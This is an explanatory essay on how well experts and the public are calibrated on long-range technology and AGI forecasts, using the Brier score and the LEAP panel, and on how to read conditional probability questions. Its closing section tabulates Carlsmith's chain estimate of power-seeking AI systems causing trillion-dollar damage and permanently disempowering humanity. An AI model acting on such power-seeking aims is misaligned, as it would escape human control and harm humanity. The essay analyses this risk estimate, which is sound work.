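# How well calibrated experts and the public are on long-range technology forecasts, and how to read conditional and unconditional probability questions

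## What calibration is, and why technology forecasts are hard to test

Long-range technology forecasts estimate, years or decades ahead, whether and when a technology will arrive and how widely people will use it. They come from expert surveys, forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and extrapolated trends, and many are probabilities. For example, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert on a panel of 339 gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one of them when the panel answered. The panel, known as LEAP, is a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025.

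Governments, companies and funders consult long-range technology forecasts when they choose what to prepare for. Whether they should depends on how good the forecasters are, and they can't wait until 2040 to find out whether a forecast for that year was right. The usual measure of forecasting skill is calibration, which works well for rain forecasts but much less well for technology forecasts.

### What a probability forecast claims

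Suppose that by 2041 AI has not helped solve any of the problems. This would not prove the expert who gave 60% wrong, because a 60% forecast leaves a 40% chance of this outcome. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

A single outcome carries some information. If one person gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 30%, and it doesn't happen, that result was seven times as likely under the second forecast (70% against 10%), so a reader should shift some trust toward the second person. But this only compares the two forecasts, and doesn't show whether the right number was 30%, 5% or 55%.

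Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. Judging it requires many forecasts. In an early example from the U.S. Weather Bureau, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. When the forecaster gave rain less than a 20% chance, it rained 7% of the time. When he gave 60 to 79%, it rained 40% of the time, and when he gave 80% or more, it rained only half the time. He could plainly tell wet periods from dry ones, but his probabilities were too high, and Brier advised him to adjust his scale.

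Discrimination is the ability to tell wet from dry, or more generally, how far a forecaster gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. Much of the literature calls this "resolution". *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), for example, prompts a language model to act as a star forecaster and aim for both calibration and resolution. "Discrimination" is less ambiguous, because "resolution" also commonly means the settling of a forecasting question.

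### The Brier score

Brier proposed a single number that captures both qualities. In its modern form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Brier himself added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs to 2 and his figures are twice today's.)

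The score rewards honesty. If a person believes that an event has probability $p$ but states $q$, the score she should expect is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. Someone who believes 70% and states 70% expects 0.21; if she rounds up to 100% to sound decisive, she expects 0.30. Brier's complaint about earlier scoring systems was that they tempted forecasters to play the system instead of forecasting the weather, and he wrote that anyone who tried to beat this one with only zeros and ones would be "fooling nobody but himself".

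Take ten forecasts at 80%, of which six come true. The six hits contribute $0.2^2 = 0.04$ each and the four misses $0.8^2 = 0.64$ each, so the average is 0.28. Of this, 0.24 comes from the base rate, the overall frequency of the event: $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ is the score of a person who knew that six in ten would happen and nothing else. The other 0.04 is miscalibration, the squared gap between the 80% stated and the 60% that occurred. Discrimination contributes nothing, because this forecaster gave every event the same number. When a forecaster does sort events, the sorting lowers the score, as in the last row here:

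| Forecasts for the same ten events | Base rate | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten (six happen) | 0.24 | +0.04 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 60% for all ten (six happen) | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five (four happen), 40% for five (two happen) | 0.24 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.20 |

The middle row shows that calibration alone is a modest achievement. A person can be perfectly calibrated by always giving the base rate, with no idea which events will happen. Brier thought forecasters without skill should do this, using the climate record. In his ten-case example, where it rained three times, a constant 30% forecast would have scored 0.21 on today's scale, while the actual forecasts scored about 0.10. A technology without precedent has no comparable record from which to take a base rate.

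### Which kind of overconfidence matters

Forecasters are often called overconfident, but the word covers three different errors. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes them using examples from a ten-question quiz. A student who thinks he got five right when he got three has overestimated himself. A student who believes her score was the best in the class, when half the class beat her, has made the error called overplacement. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five, their beliefs were overprecise, even though most of them were right.

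Overestimation and overplacement depend on the task and tend to move in opposite directions. On hard quizzes, people overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others, and on easy quizzes the reverse happens. Overprecision is more consistent. In the studies Moore and Healy reviewed, how researchers asked the question changed the size of the effect but did not reverse it, and people's 90% confidence ranges contained the right answer less than half the time.

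Overprecision is the form of overconfidence to watch for in forecasts of dates and ranges. Technology forecasters have to say how wide the range of plausible years is, and they rarely have to guess their own quiz scores or their rank among colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarizes a LEAP wave from April and May 2026 in which panelists gave dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If ranges between the 25% and 75% dates are well calibrated, the true date falls inside them half the time. If it falls inside less often, the ranges are too narrow, and a planner who prepares only for 2039 to 2065 is preparing for too few years. A range can also be wide enough but too early or too late, in which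 case the dates need to be shifted rather than spread further apart.

### Why technology forecasts resist testing

The AGI question is much harder to test than a forecast of rain tomorrow, because the date is distant, the event happens at most once, and people can disagree about what counts as AGI. Forecasts that advanced technology will cause human extinction are even harder to test, because nobody would be alive to score them if they came true.

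The most obvious difficulty is the long wait for results. Brier's colleagues forecast rain for six-hour periods and had results to study within months. A forecast for 2040 gives its author no feedback for many years, and by then the decision it was meant to inform will be long past. Murphy and colleagues therefore ask the same people short-range and long-range questions, hoping that accuracy on the short-range ones will show whom to trust on the long-range ones, but this approach needs evidence that accuracy carries over. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction, warns that a person may be well calibrated on next year's benchmark score and poorly calibrated on when machines will reach human-level intelligence. When Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues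 (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked a small group of specialists what research on AI forecasting should tackle, validating partly unresolved forecasts was already among the highest priorities.

A long horizon also gives a forecast time to affect the outcome it predicts. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows at a regular pace, became a baseline for the semiconductor industry's roadmaps, and Gordon Moore described it as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Such a forecast can be useful to the industry, but its accuracy is weak evidence of foresight because the forecast helped bring about the result.

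AGI will arrive once or not at all, so we can't check an 80% forecast of it against a frequency of arrivals. The only way to apply calibration is to pool that forecast with the same person's other 80% forecasts, most of which are about something else. This tests the person's overall calibration rather than the AGI forecast, and it can hide poor calibration on technology. Suppose someone's 80% forecasts come true 90% of the time on elections but only 40% of the time on technologies. If four-fifths of those forecasts are about elections, her overall hit rate is exactly 80%, and she appears perfectly calibrated.

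Forecasts with vague targets are also hard to test, because two people who read a question differently can each claim afterwards to have been right. Gruetzemacher and colleagues contrast most AI forecasts with one that worked: in 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extrapolated the ratings of chess programs and correctly predicted that a machine would pass the human champion's level in 1997. Chess had an accepted rating scale, but there is no comparable measure of progress towards "high-level machine intelligence", the target of several large surveys. Writing clear questions is hard even for specialists, and Murphy and colleagues had to drop one of theirs, about AI use in school lessons, because so many respondents misread it.

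Tight rules solve this, but they can make a question test something other than what readers want to know. The Millennium Prize question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which it won't do until at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, noticed this while working through the question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2% mostly reflects the waiting period, since a correct proof published in 2026 would still leave the 2027 question at "no". A score on that question would reward careful reading of the rules, which is a real skill, but not the one a policymaker has in mind when asking how soon AI will do great mathematics.

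The AGI question handles this difficulty in another way. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. No one can measure this across the economy, so the question resolves when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that such a system exists. This makes it an intersubjective question, one settled by a group's future judgment instead of an observable fact. Strictly, panelists are forecasting what the panel will think, and their forecasts can be scored only if the panel still exists when the question has to be resolved, perhaps in 2090.

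Scoring does not work for forecasts of human extinction. If extinction happens, no one will be left to compute the Brier scores. If it does not, a person who gave 10% gets 0.01 and a person who gave 1% gets 0.0001, so the lower forecast gets the better score. The formula normally rewards people for reporting what they believe, but here the best strategy is to answer 0% regardless of belief. Paying people for accuracy would strengthen that incentive.

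### How many forecasts it takes

Even without these obstacles, it would take a surprisingly large number of clear, resolved technology questions to learn much about a forecaster's calibration.

The six hits out of ten in the example above look like overconfidence. But someone whose 80% forecasts are exactly right will get six or fewer hits out of ten about one time in eight, by luck alone. With 64 independent forecasts at 80%, the standard error of the hit rate (the typical size of the chance error) is

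$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{64}} = 0.05,$$

or 5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated person would usually land anywhere between 70% and 90%. To cut the standard error to 1 point takes 1,600 forecasts, all at the same stated probability.

This arithmetic also assumes that the questions are independent, and AI questions are not. Benchmark scores, self-driving taxis, AI-discovered drugs and AI-assisted proofs all depend in part on how fast the underlying technology advances, so a year of fast progress moves them all in the same direction. Both of Mayland's worked examples show this dependence. He based his Millennium Prize forecast partly on the general pace of AI progress. He also forecast that self-driving cars would provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with an expert median of 7.3%, and guessed that the experts saw a stronger link than he did between AI progress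 and the number of self-driving cars in use.

Even a weak correlation between outcomes makes the estimate much less precise. If the outcomes of the 64 questions have a correlation of just 0.1 with one another (an illustrative figure), the standard error rises from 5 points to about 13.5, and the 64 questions carry roughly as much information as nine independent ones. Adding more questions about the same period barely helps, because at that correlation the standard error never falls below 12.6 points. If a panel proves too slow on thirty AI questions in one year, the result is some evidence about its calibration, but it is closer to one independent observation than to thirty.

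Adding more forecasters does not fix this either. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. Three hundred experts who read the same papers can agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction.

### Who the forecasters are

Most of the evidence compares up to three groups of people, and the way each group came together affects what a comparison can show.

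Domain experts are people whom researchers choose for their knowledge of the subject. Earlier AI surveys mostly invited authors from machine-learning and computer-science conferences. LEAP invites a wider group: highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutions. It chooses these groups because policymakers would be most inclined to consult them. Invitees can also recommend others who meet LEAP's criteria, which do not require a forecasting record.

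Superforecasters are selected only for their accuracy. Philip Tetlock and his collaborators first gave the name to the most accurate 2% of participants in a given year of a forecasting tournament sponsored in the 2010s by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. A smaller number earned it later through Good Judgment Inc., a company that runs open forecasting contests. The original selection ranked participants by accuracy at the end of a season that lasted about nine months and generally had more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). By the arithmetic above, some people must reach the top of such a ranking by luck. But Murphy and colleagues cite research in which the group stayed accurate over several years, so luck cannot be the main explanation. However, the questions were about world politics, and a nine-month season can only test foresight over months.

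LEAP's public group consists of Americans from an online research platform who had been highly engaged in earlier multi-week studies. The researchers then recruited extra Republicans over 50 and people whose education ended with high school, and they weight the answers to match the US population. The group therefore resembles the country in age, income and party, but its members aren't typical, because most people never volunteer for weeks of forecasting exercises.

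The groups also spent different amounts of time on the surveys. In LEAP's first three waves, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. A gap in accuracy between superforecasters and experts could therefore come from forecasting skill, subject knowledge or the extra time. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis yet for deciding how to weigh forecasting skill against subject knowledge on a question like AGI.

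## How to read conditional and unconditional probability questions

In spring 2026, the LEAP experts forecast how likely AGI is to arrive before 2100 and, if it does, when. Their answer to the first question is an unconditional probability, which takes into account every way the world could go. Their dates are conditional, because they cover only the futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. News stories and summaries often leave out this condition, and so report that the experts expect AGI by a certain year when the experts think it will probably not have arrived by then.

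### Counting futures

The unconditional probability of an event A is written $P(A)$. The conditional probability $P(A \mid B)$, read "the probability of A given B", is the chance of A among only those futures in which B holds:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}.$$

It helps to count. Imagine a hundred equally likely futures. Let B be rapid AI progress and A be economic growth above 4% a year. Suppose AI progress is rapid in 20 of the futures, and growth tops 4% in 10 of those 20 and in 2 of the other 80. (These numbers are invented.)

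| Question | Symbol | Count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is rapid, how likely is fast growth? | $P(A \mid B)$ | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| If growth is fast, how likely is it that AI progress was rapid? | $P(B \mid A)$ | 10 of 12 | 83% |
| How likely are rapid progress and fast growth together? | $P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| How likely is fast growth? | $P(A)$ | 12 of 100 | 12% |

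All four answers describe the same beliefs, but they are easy to confuse in ordinary English. "There's a 50% chance that rapid AI progress brings fast growth" is a fair statement of the first row, but repeating it as "a 50% chance of fast growth" overstates the forecast about fourfold.

The law of total probability connects the first row to the last. It adds up the futures with B and the futures without it:

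$$P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B).$$

Here that is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.025 \times 0.8 = 0.12$. So to get from a conditional forecast to an unconditional one, a reader needs the probability of the condition and a forecast for the futures where the condition fails. (None of this shows that B would cause A, which is a separate matter.)

The third row matters for predictions with several parts. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), describes how the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, grades its predictions from the year before. A prediction with several parts counts as a hit only if every part comes true. This is the right rule, and it is strict because a combination can never be more probable than its least likely part.

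Some researchers ask people for both the probability of each scenario and a forecast conditional on it. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter's account of a 2026 study by the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast economic growth under each. They expected essentially no extra growth from slow progress, 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year from moderate progress, and a substantial boost from rapid progress, though only the AI specialists forecast growth above 4% a year in the rapid scenario.

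The same law applies to averages. Suppose a reader gives the slow scenario 30%, the moderate one 50% and the rapid one 20%, and expects extra growth of 0, 0.15 and 1.5 points in them, respectively. Her overall expectation is about 0.4 points. The figure for the rapid scenario alone is about four times as large, but she gives that scenario only a 20% chance.

### How LEAP asks its questions

LEAP sends its panel a new survey, called a wave, about once a month. Murphy and colleagues plan to continue for at least three years and to repeat old questions from the second year on, so that they can track changes in both individual and group forecasts. Each question comes with background information, past values where they exist, and the rules the researchers will use to resolve it. Panelists also give written reasons for their forecasts.

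When the answer is a quantity, LEAP asks panelists for percentiles as well as a best guess. For example, the median expert's middle forecast for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 was 18%. Panelists also gave a 25th percentile, the value they thought the true share had a 25% chance of falling below. The experts' median for that was 9%, so the typical expert was 75% sure that the share would be at least 9%. The dates in the AGI question work the same way.

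Most earlier surveys of AI experts either paid people just for taking part or didn't pay them. LEAP ties part of the payment to accuracy, using scoring rules that, like the Brier score, reward panelists for reporting what they believe. This can only work on questions that resolve while the panelists can still be paid, which explains much of how LEAP words its questions, including the one that went wrong.

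The survey's low response rate is a weaker point. Murphy and colleagues drew up lists totaling 4,013 people in computer science, economics, industry and policy, and 280 of them completed at least one survey. The remaining 59 of the 339 experts came from referrals and other sources. To correct for nonresponse, the researchers give more weight to respondents who resemble those who didn't answer, and they report that this leaves their main conclusions unchanged. Reweighting can adjust only for characteristics they observed, though. If people who find AI exciting are more likely to answer a long survey about it, weighting by field or career stage won't remove the effect.

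### The AGI question, step by step

The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely it is that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave 80%. The median dates for that agreement (25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065) assume that it happens before 2100.

Treat these for now as the views of one person. To find her unconditional probability of AGI by 2050, apply the law of total probability with "AGI arrives before 2100" as the condition. In futures where the condition fails, the chance of AGI by 2050 is zero, so only one term is left:

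$$P(\text{by 2050}) = 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40.$$

In the same way she gives 20% to AGI by 2039 and 60% to AGI by 2065. Her beliefs divide the future into five equally likely parts:

| When a majority agrees that AGI exists | If it happens before 2100 | Unconditionally |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 25% | 20% |
| 2051 to 2065 | 25% | 20% |
| 2066 to 2099 | 25% | 20% |
| Not before 2100 | – | 20% |

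Her unconditional median is the year by which her overall probability of AGI reaches 50%. She gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, so this is the year by which her conditional probability reaches $0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5\%$. That is halfway between her conditional probabilities of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation puts the median in 2057 or 2058. The range from 2039 to 2065 holds half the probability if AGI arrives before 2100, but 40% overall.

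The size of this seven- or eight-year gap depends on the probability given to AGI this century. Someone who gives it a 55% chance can have the same conditional median of 2050, but her unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is then 27.5%. If she gives it less than 50%, she has no unconditional median before 2100, even if her conditional median is still 2050.

This is why "experts expect AGI by 2050" misreports the answer. On these figures, the typical expert gives a 60% chance that AGI will *not* have arrived by 2050, as judged by a majority of the panel. The Institute states the condition correctly in its text, but its heading for the result gives 2050 as the median forecast without the condition. Lee, who complains that the *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, also omits the condition when giving LEAP's median as 2050.

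The correction also changes how the AGI forecast fits with the panel's other forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarizes the next wave, in which panelists gave the chance that AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. This question was unconditional, and the median expert gave 62%. The right comparison is with the corrected 40% for AGI by 2050, rather than the conditional 50%. A person who held both views would have to give at least a 22% chance that AI causes such an event and the panel has still not declared AGI by 2050, so much of the risk these experts forecast doesn't depend on AGI.

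### Medians don't multiply

That calculation combines the middle answers to two separate questions, 80% and 2050, as if one person had given both. Different people may have given them.

Take three panelists:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050, unconditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Ben | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Cal | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

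The medians in the first two columns match LEAP's, and multiplying them gives 40%. But the median of the panelists' unconditional probabilities is 25%. With other numbers, multiplying the medians could give a figure that is too low instead of too high.

How far the 40% is off for the real panel depends on how panelists' two answers are related. If the panelists who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest, the same person is in the middle on both questions and the multiplication is exact. That pattern seems likely, since both answers depend on how fast someone thinks AI is moving, so 40% is probably a decent approximation. Multiplying each panelist's two answers and then taking the median would give a better figure.

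When people divide 100% among several outcomes, the median answers may not sum to 100%. Suppose three people give slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 60/30/10, 30/60/10 and 20/20/60. The medians are 30, 30 and 10, which total 70%. Murphy and colleagues report averages on questions like this because the averages always sum to 100%.

A skeptic who gives AGI a 5% chance this century can still estimate when it would arrive if it did, and a simple median counts her date as much as that of someone who gives 95%. If skeptics tend to name late years, they push the conditional median later, even though they think AGI will almost certainly not arrive this century.

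### Date questions without a "never"

LEAP asks separately whether a technology will arrive. Many surveys ask only what year something will happen, which leaves people who doubt it will ever happen with no good answer.

The typical LEAP expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If asked for the year by which AGI is as likely as not, she could, with the same beliefs, say 2050 if she assumes that AGI arrives, or 2057 or 2058 if she also counts the futures in which it doesn't. Someone who gives arrival before 2100 a 45% chance has no correct unconditional answer before that year, so she has to assume arrival, pick a year so distant that it amounts to "never", or skip the question.

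How researchers treat "never" answers matters just as much. Suppose ten people answer, three say "never", and the other seven say 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060, 2070 and 2090. If the researchers drop the "never" answers, the median is 2050. If they count "never" as later than any date, the median is midway between 2060 and 2070, or about 2065, which is fifteen years later.

A clean alternative is to fix the year and ask for the probability, as in "How likely is AGI by 2050?" A person who thinks it will never happen can answer 0%. (People don't always give consistent answers to the two formats, which is a separate problem.)

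### Conditions that headlines drop

Other conditions are about the world in which the technology develops. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine-learning researchers, asks about high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its estimate of a 50% chance by 2047 holds "if science continues undisrupted". The PYMNTS headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* includes the year but omits the condition.

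Does that matter? The law of total probability puts a limit on it. Rearranged, it gives

$$P(A) - P(A \mid B) = P(\text{not } B)\,\big[P(A \mid \text{not } B) - P(A \mid B)\big],$$

and the difference in the square brackets can't be larger than 1 in either direction. So dropping a condition can change a probability by at most the chance that the condition fails. If a reader thinks there is a 15% chance that war, disaster or something similar seriously disrupts science before 2047, and a 10% chance of such machines by then in that case, her unconditional figure is $0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.1 = 0.44$. The headline is too high, but not by a lot.

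By the same rule, dropping a condition is serious when the condition has a good chance of failing. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, publishes regular forecasts of when AI will automate AI research. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted that they had not been clear about what they were forecasting. Their supporting documents implied that they allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but in practice they had hardly thought about slowdowns, and some of them had assumed there would be none. They decided to forecast from then on what happens if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is sensible, and they think it is more informative than guessing at politics. But a change between an old forecast and a new one could come partly from the new condition.

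In the next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, released in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that an AI good enough for a company to prefer it to all its human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The rest of the title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits that condition. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a commentary on the update, puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50% and adds that timelines get longer if labs or governments act together to slow the pace.

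How much longer the unconditional timeline is depends on how likely a substantial slowdown is. Suppose someone gives the 2027 arrival a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. Her unconditional probability is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45$, so she considers the arrival likely if there is no slowdown but slightly unlikely overall.

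In each of these examples, leaving out the condition makes the forecast date look too early. The conditions "AGI arrives this century", "science continues undisrupted" and "nobody slows things down" all exclude futures in which the technology comes late or never.

Sometimes a headline leaves it unclear whether a forecast is conditional. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* introduces forecasts that include a ten-year jump in life expectancy. The title could mean that the panelists expect this jump, or that they expect it only if AI progress is rapid. Those are very different predictions, and only the wording of the survey question can show which one the panelists made.

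### The "rapid progress" question

An instructive misreading involves a question from LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025. The researchers described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at that date, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%.

Murphy and colleagues reported in a November 2025 paper that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the world most closely matching the rapid scenario. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* then said that experts gave the tech leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening".

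Readers of the paper objected that nobody had asked the experts for that chance. Three questions had become mixed up:

- How likely is it that progress will be rapid?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The panel answered the question about the share, a footnote described the question about the most common choice, and the main text presented the result as a belief about progress itself. Even a perfectly logical person can give different answers to these three questions.

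Take a panelist who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She thinks the panel is decent but fallible. If progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be its most common choice, and if progress isn't rapid, there is still a 20% chance that the panel will pick "rapid" by mistake. By the law of total probability, the chance that the panel picks "rapid" is

$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 = 0.36.$$

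She believes there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid, but her correct answer about the panel's choice is 36%. The answer is higher because she thinks progress probably won't be rapid, so there are many more futures in which the panel could wrongly choose "rapid" than futures in which it could miss rapid progress. Much of the gap comes from her suspicion that the panel leans towards "rapid", but if she thought it had a 10% chance of error either way, her answer would still be 28%.

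The share of the panel that chooses "rapid" isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win the election. Suppose our panelist expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. The researchers scored answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by the probability she gives each case, which is again 36%. If they had used absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Probably few panelists worked this out during a survey whose scenario descriptions ran to several pages. One superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread the question.

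It is no easier to work backwards from the published average of 23% to the probability the experts gave rapid progress. If they reasoned exactly like this panelist, that probability would be only about 4%. If they instead expected 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" in a rapid world and 5% otherwise, it would be about 33%. Nothing in the survey shows which is closer.

A smaller problem was that panelists had to choose the "best match" among three scenarios, so a world that falls well short of the rapid scenario could still count as rapid if the other two fit even worse. Gizmodo treats the details of the rapid scenario, such as AI writing Pulitzer-worthy novels and independently finding new cures for cancer, as things that will happen, when the scenario only had to fit better than the other two.

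The Institute's researchers asked about the panel's vote because people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, which would make a direct forecast of "rapid progress" impossible to score. The Institute can count the panel's votes, so it can pay for accurate forecasts. The researchers also argued that a group's judgment deserves more trust than one person's, and that even a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can usefully predict what his colleagues will say. They replied that the problem with this question had no large effect on the results, because each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

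The defense of the design and the last point are both fair, but being easy to score doesn't make a vote share a probability. A forecaster who expects the panel to split evenly may think progress has an even chance, or she may think the panel's votes will have little to do with progress. Also asking forecasters directly how likely they thought progress was would have distinguished these views, though it would have made the survey longer.

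The Institute accepted the correction within weeks. The paper now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) used the corrected wording when he summarized the results that December.

The AGI question of 2026 has a similar design but avoids the most serious problem. Panelists gave the probability of a majority verdict, so the 80% is a probability. But someone who thinks the panel might refuse to recognize AGI, or might declare it too early, should give a different probability from the one she assigns to AGI itself.

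### Scoring a conditional forecast

Suppose a forecaster says that if Congress passes a certain law by 2028, there is a 70% chance that some technology will be in wide use by 2035. If Congress doesn't pass the law by then, there is no outcome to compare with the 70%. The usual practice is to annul the question, which means nobody gains or loses by it.

Annulment preserves the incentive to be honest. A forecaster receives the Brier penalty only if the condition B happens, so her expected penalty is the usual one multiplied by $P(B)$. This makes the expected penalty smaller, but she still minimizes it by stating what she believes. Annulment does weaken the incentive to think hard, because if the condition has a 2% chance, careful work on the question will almost certainly not affect her score.

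A bigger problem is that forecasts are scored only if their conditions come true, so the scored forecasts overrepresent likely conditions. Suppose 80 of 100 conditional forecasts have conditions with a 90% chance of coming true, and the other 20 have conditions with a 10% chance. On average, 72 of the first group and 2 of the second will be scored, so the unlikely conditions make up a fifth of the questions but less than 3% of the scored forecasts. A forecaster could therefore do very well on likely conditions and very badly on unlikely ones, and still appear well calibrated. Yet people often ask conditional questions because they want to know about unlikely conditions, such as a sudden leap in AI capabilities or a worldwide ban.

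A researcher may ask for the chance of some harm if a law passes and again if it doesn't, because she wants to know the difference. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, so she can never check that difference. Conditions are also often met or unmet together. If thirty questions begin "if AI progress is rapid by 2030", either all of them will be scored or none will.

LEAP's AGI dates have a similar problem. If a majority of the panel agrees in 2035 that AGI exists, the Institute can score the dates then, and the median expert's date will look too late. If AGI takes until 2090, the Institute has to wait until 2090. For decades, then, the Institute can score these forecasts only if AGI arrives early, although each year without AGI also counts somewhat against the people who named early dates. An unconditional forecast, such as a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, is easier to handle because the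 Institute can score it at the end of 2039 whether or not AGI has arrived.

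## Chains of conditional steps, and conditionals read as causes

The 40% chance of AGI by 2050 came from multiplying two probabilities. Forecasters build longer chains in the same way when they want a probability for something nobody has seen before. They list the steps that would have to happen, estimate each one, and multiply. For three steps, the rule is

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A \text{ and } B).$$

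The rule is exact whether or not the steps are independent, but the forecaster has to judge each step as if all the earlier ones had already happened. To estimate the probability of C, she has to imagine that A and B came true and ask what else would probably be true in that case.

Multiplying the steps' unconditional probabilities can give an answer that is far too low. Suppose a new technology requires ten steps, and the underlying problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each step has a 95% chance of success if the problem is easy and 45% if it's hard. Before any step is attempted, each has a 70% chance, and multiplying those ten probabilities gives about 3%. The right answer is about 30%, because there is a 50% chance that the problem is easy, and in that case all ten steps succeed about 60% of the time. A forecaster who conditions each step on the success of the earlier ones would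 give 70% to the first, 79% to the second, 86% to the third and 95% to the tenth, since each success is further evidence that the problem is easy.

The product is also very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. Ten steps at 70% give about 3%, while ten at 85% give about 20%. Hardly anyone can tell a 70% chance from an 85% chance when the event has no precedent.

### Two chains about AI

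In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that by 2070 humanity permanently loses power to AI systems it can't control. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans.

| Step, given all the earlier ones | Estimate | Product so far |
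|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
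| The loss is an existential catastrophe, destroying humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

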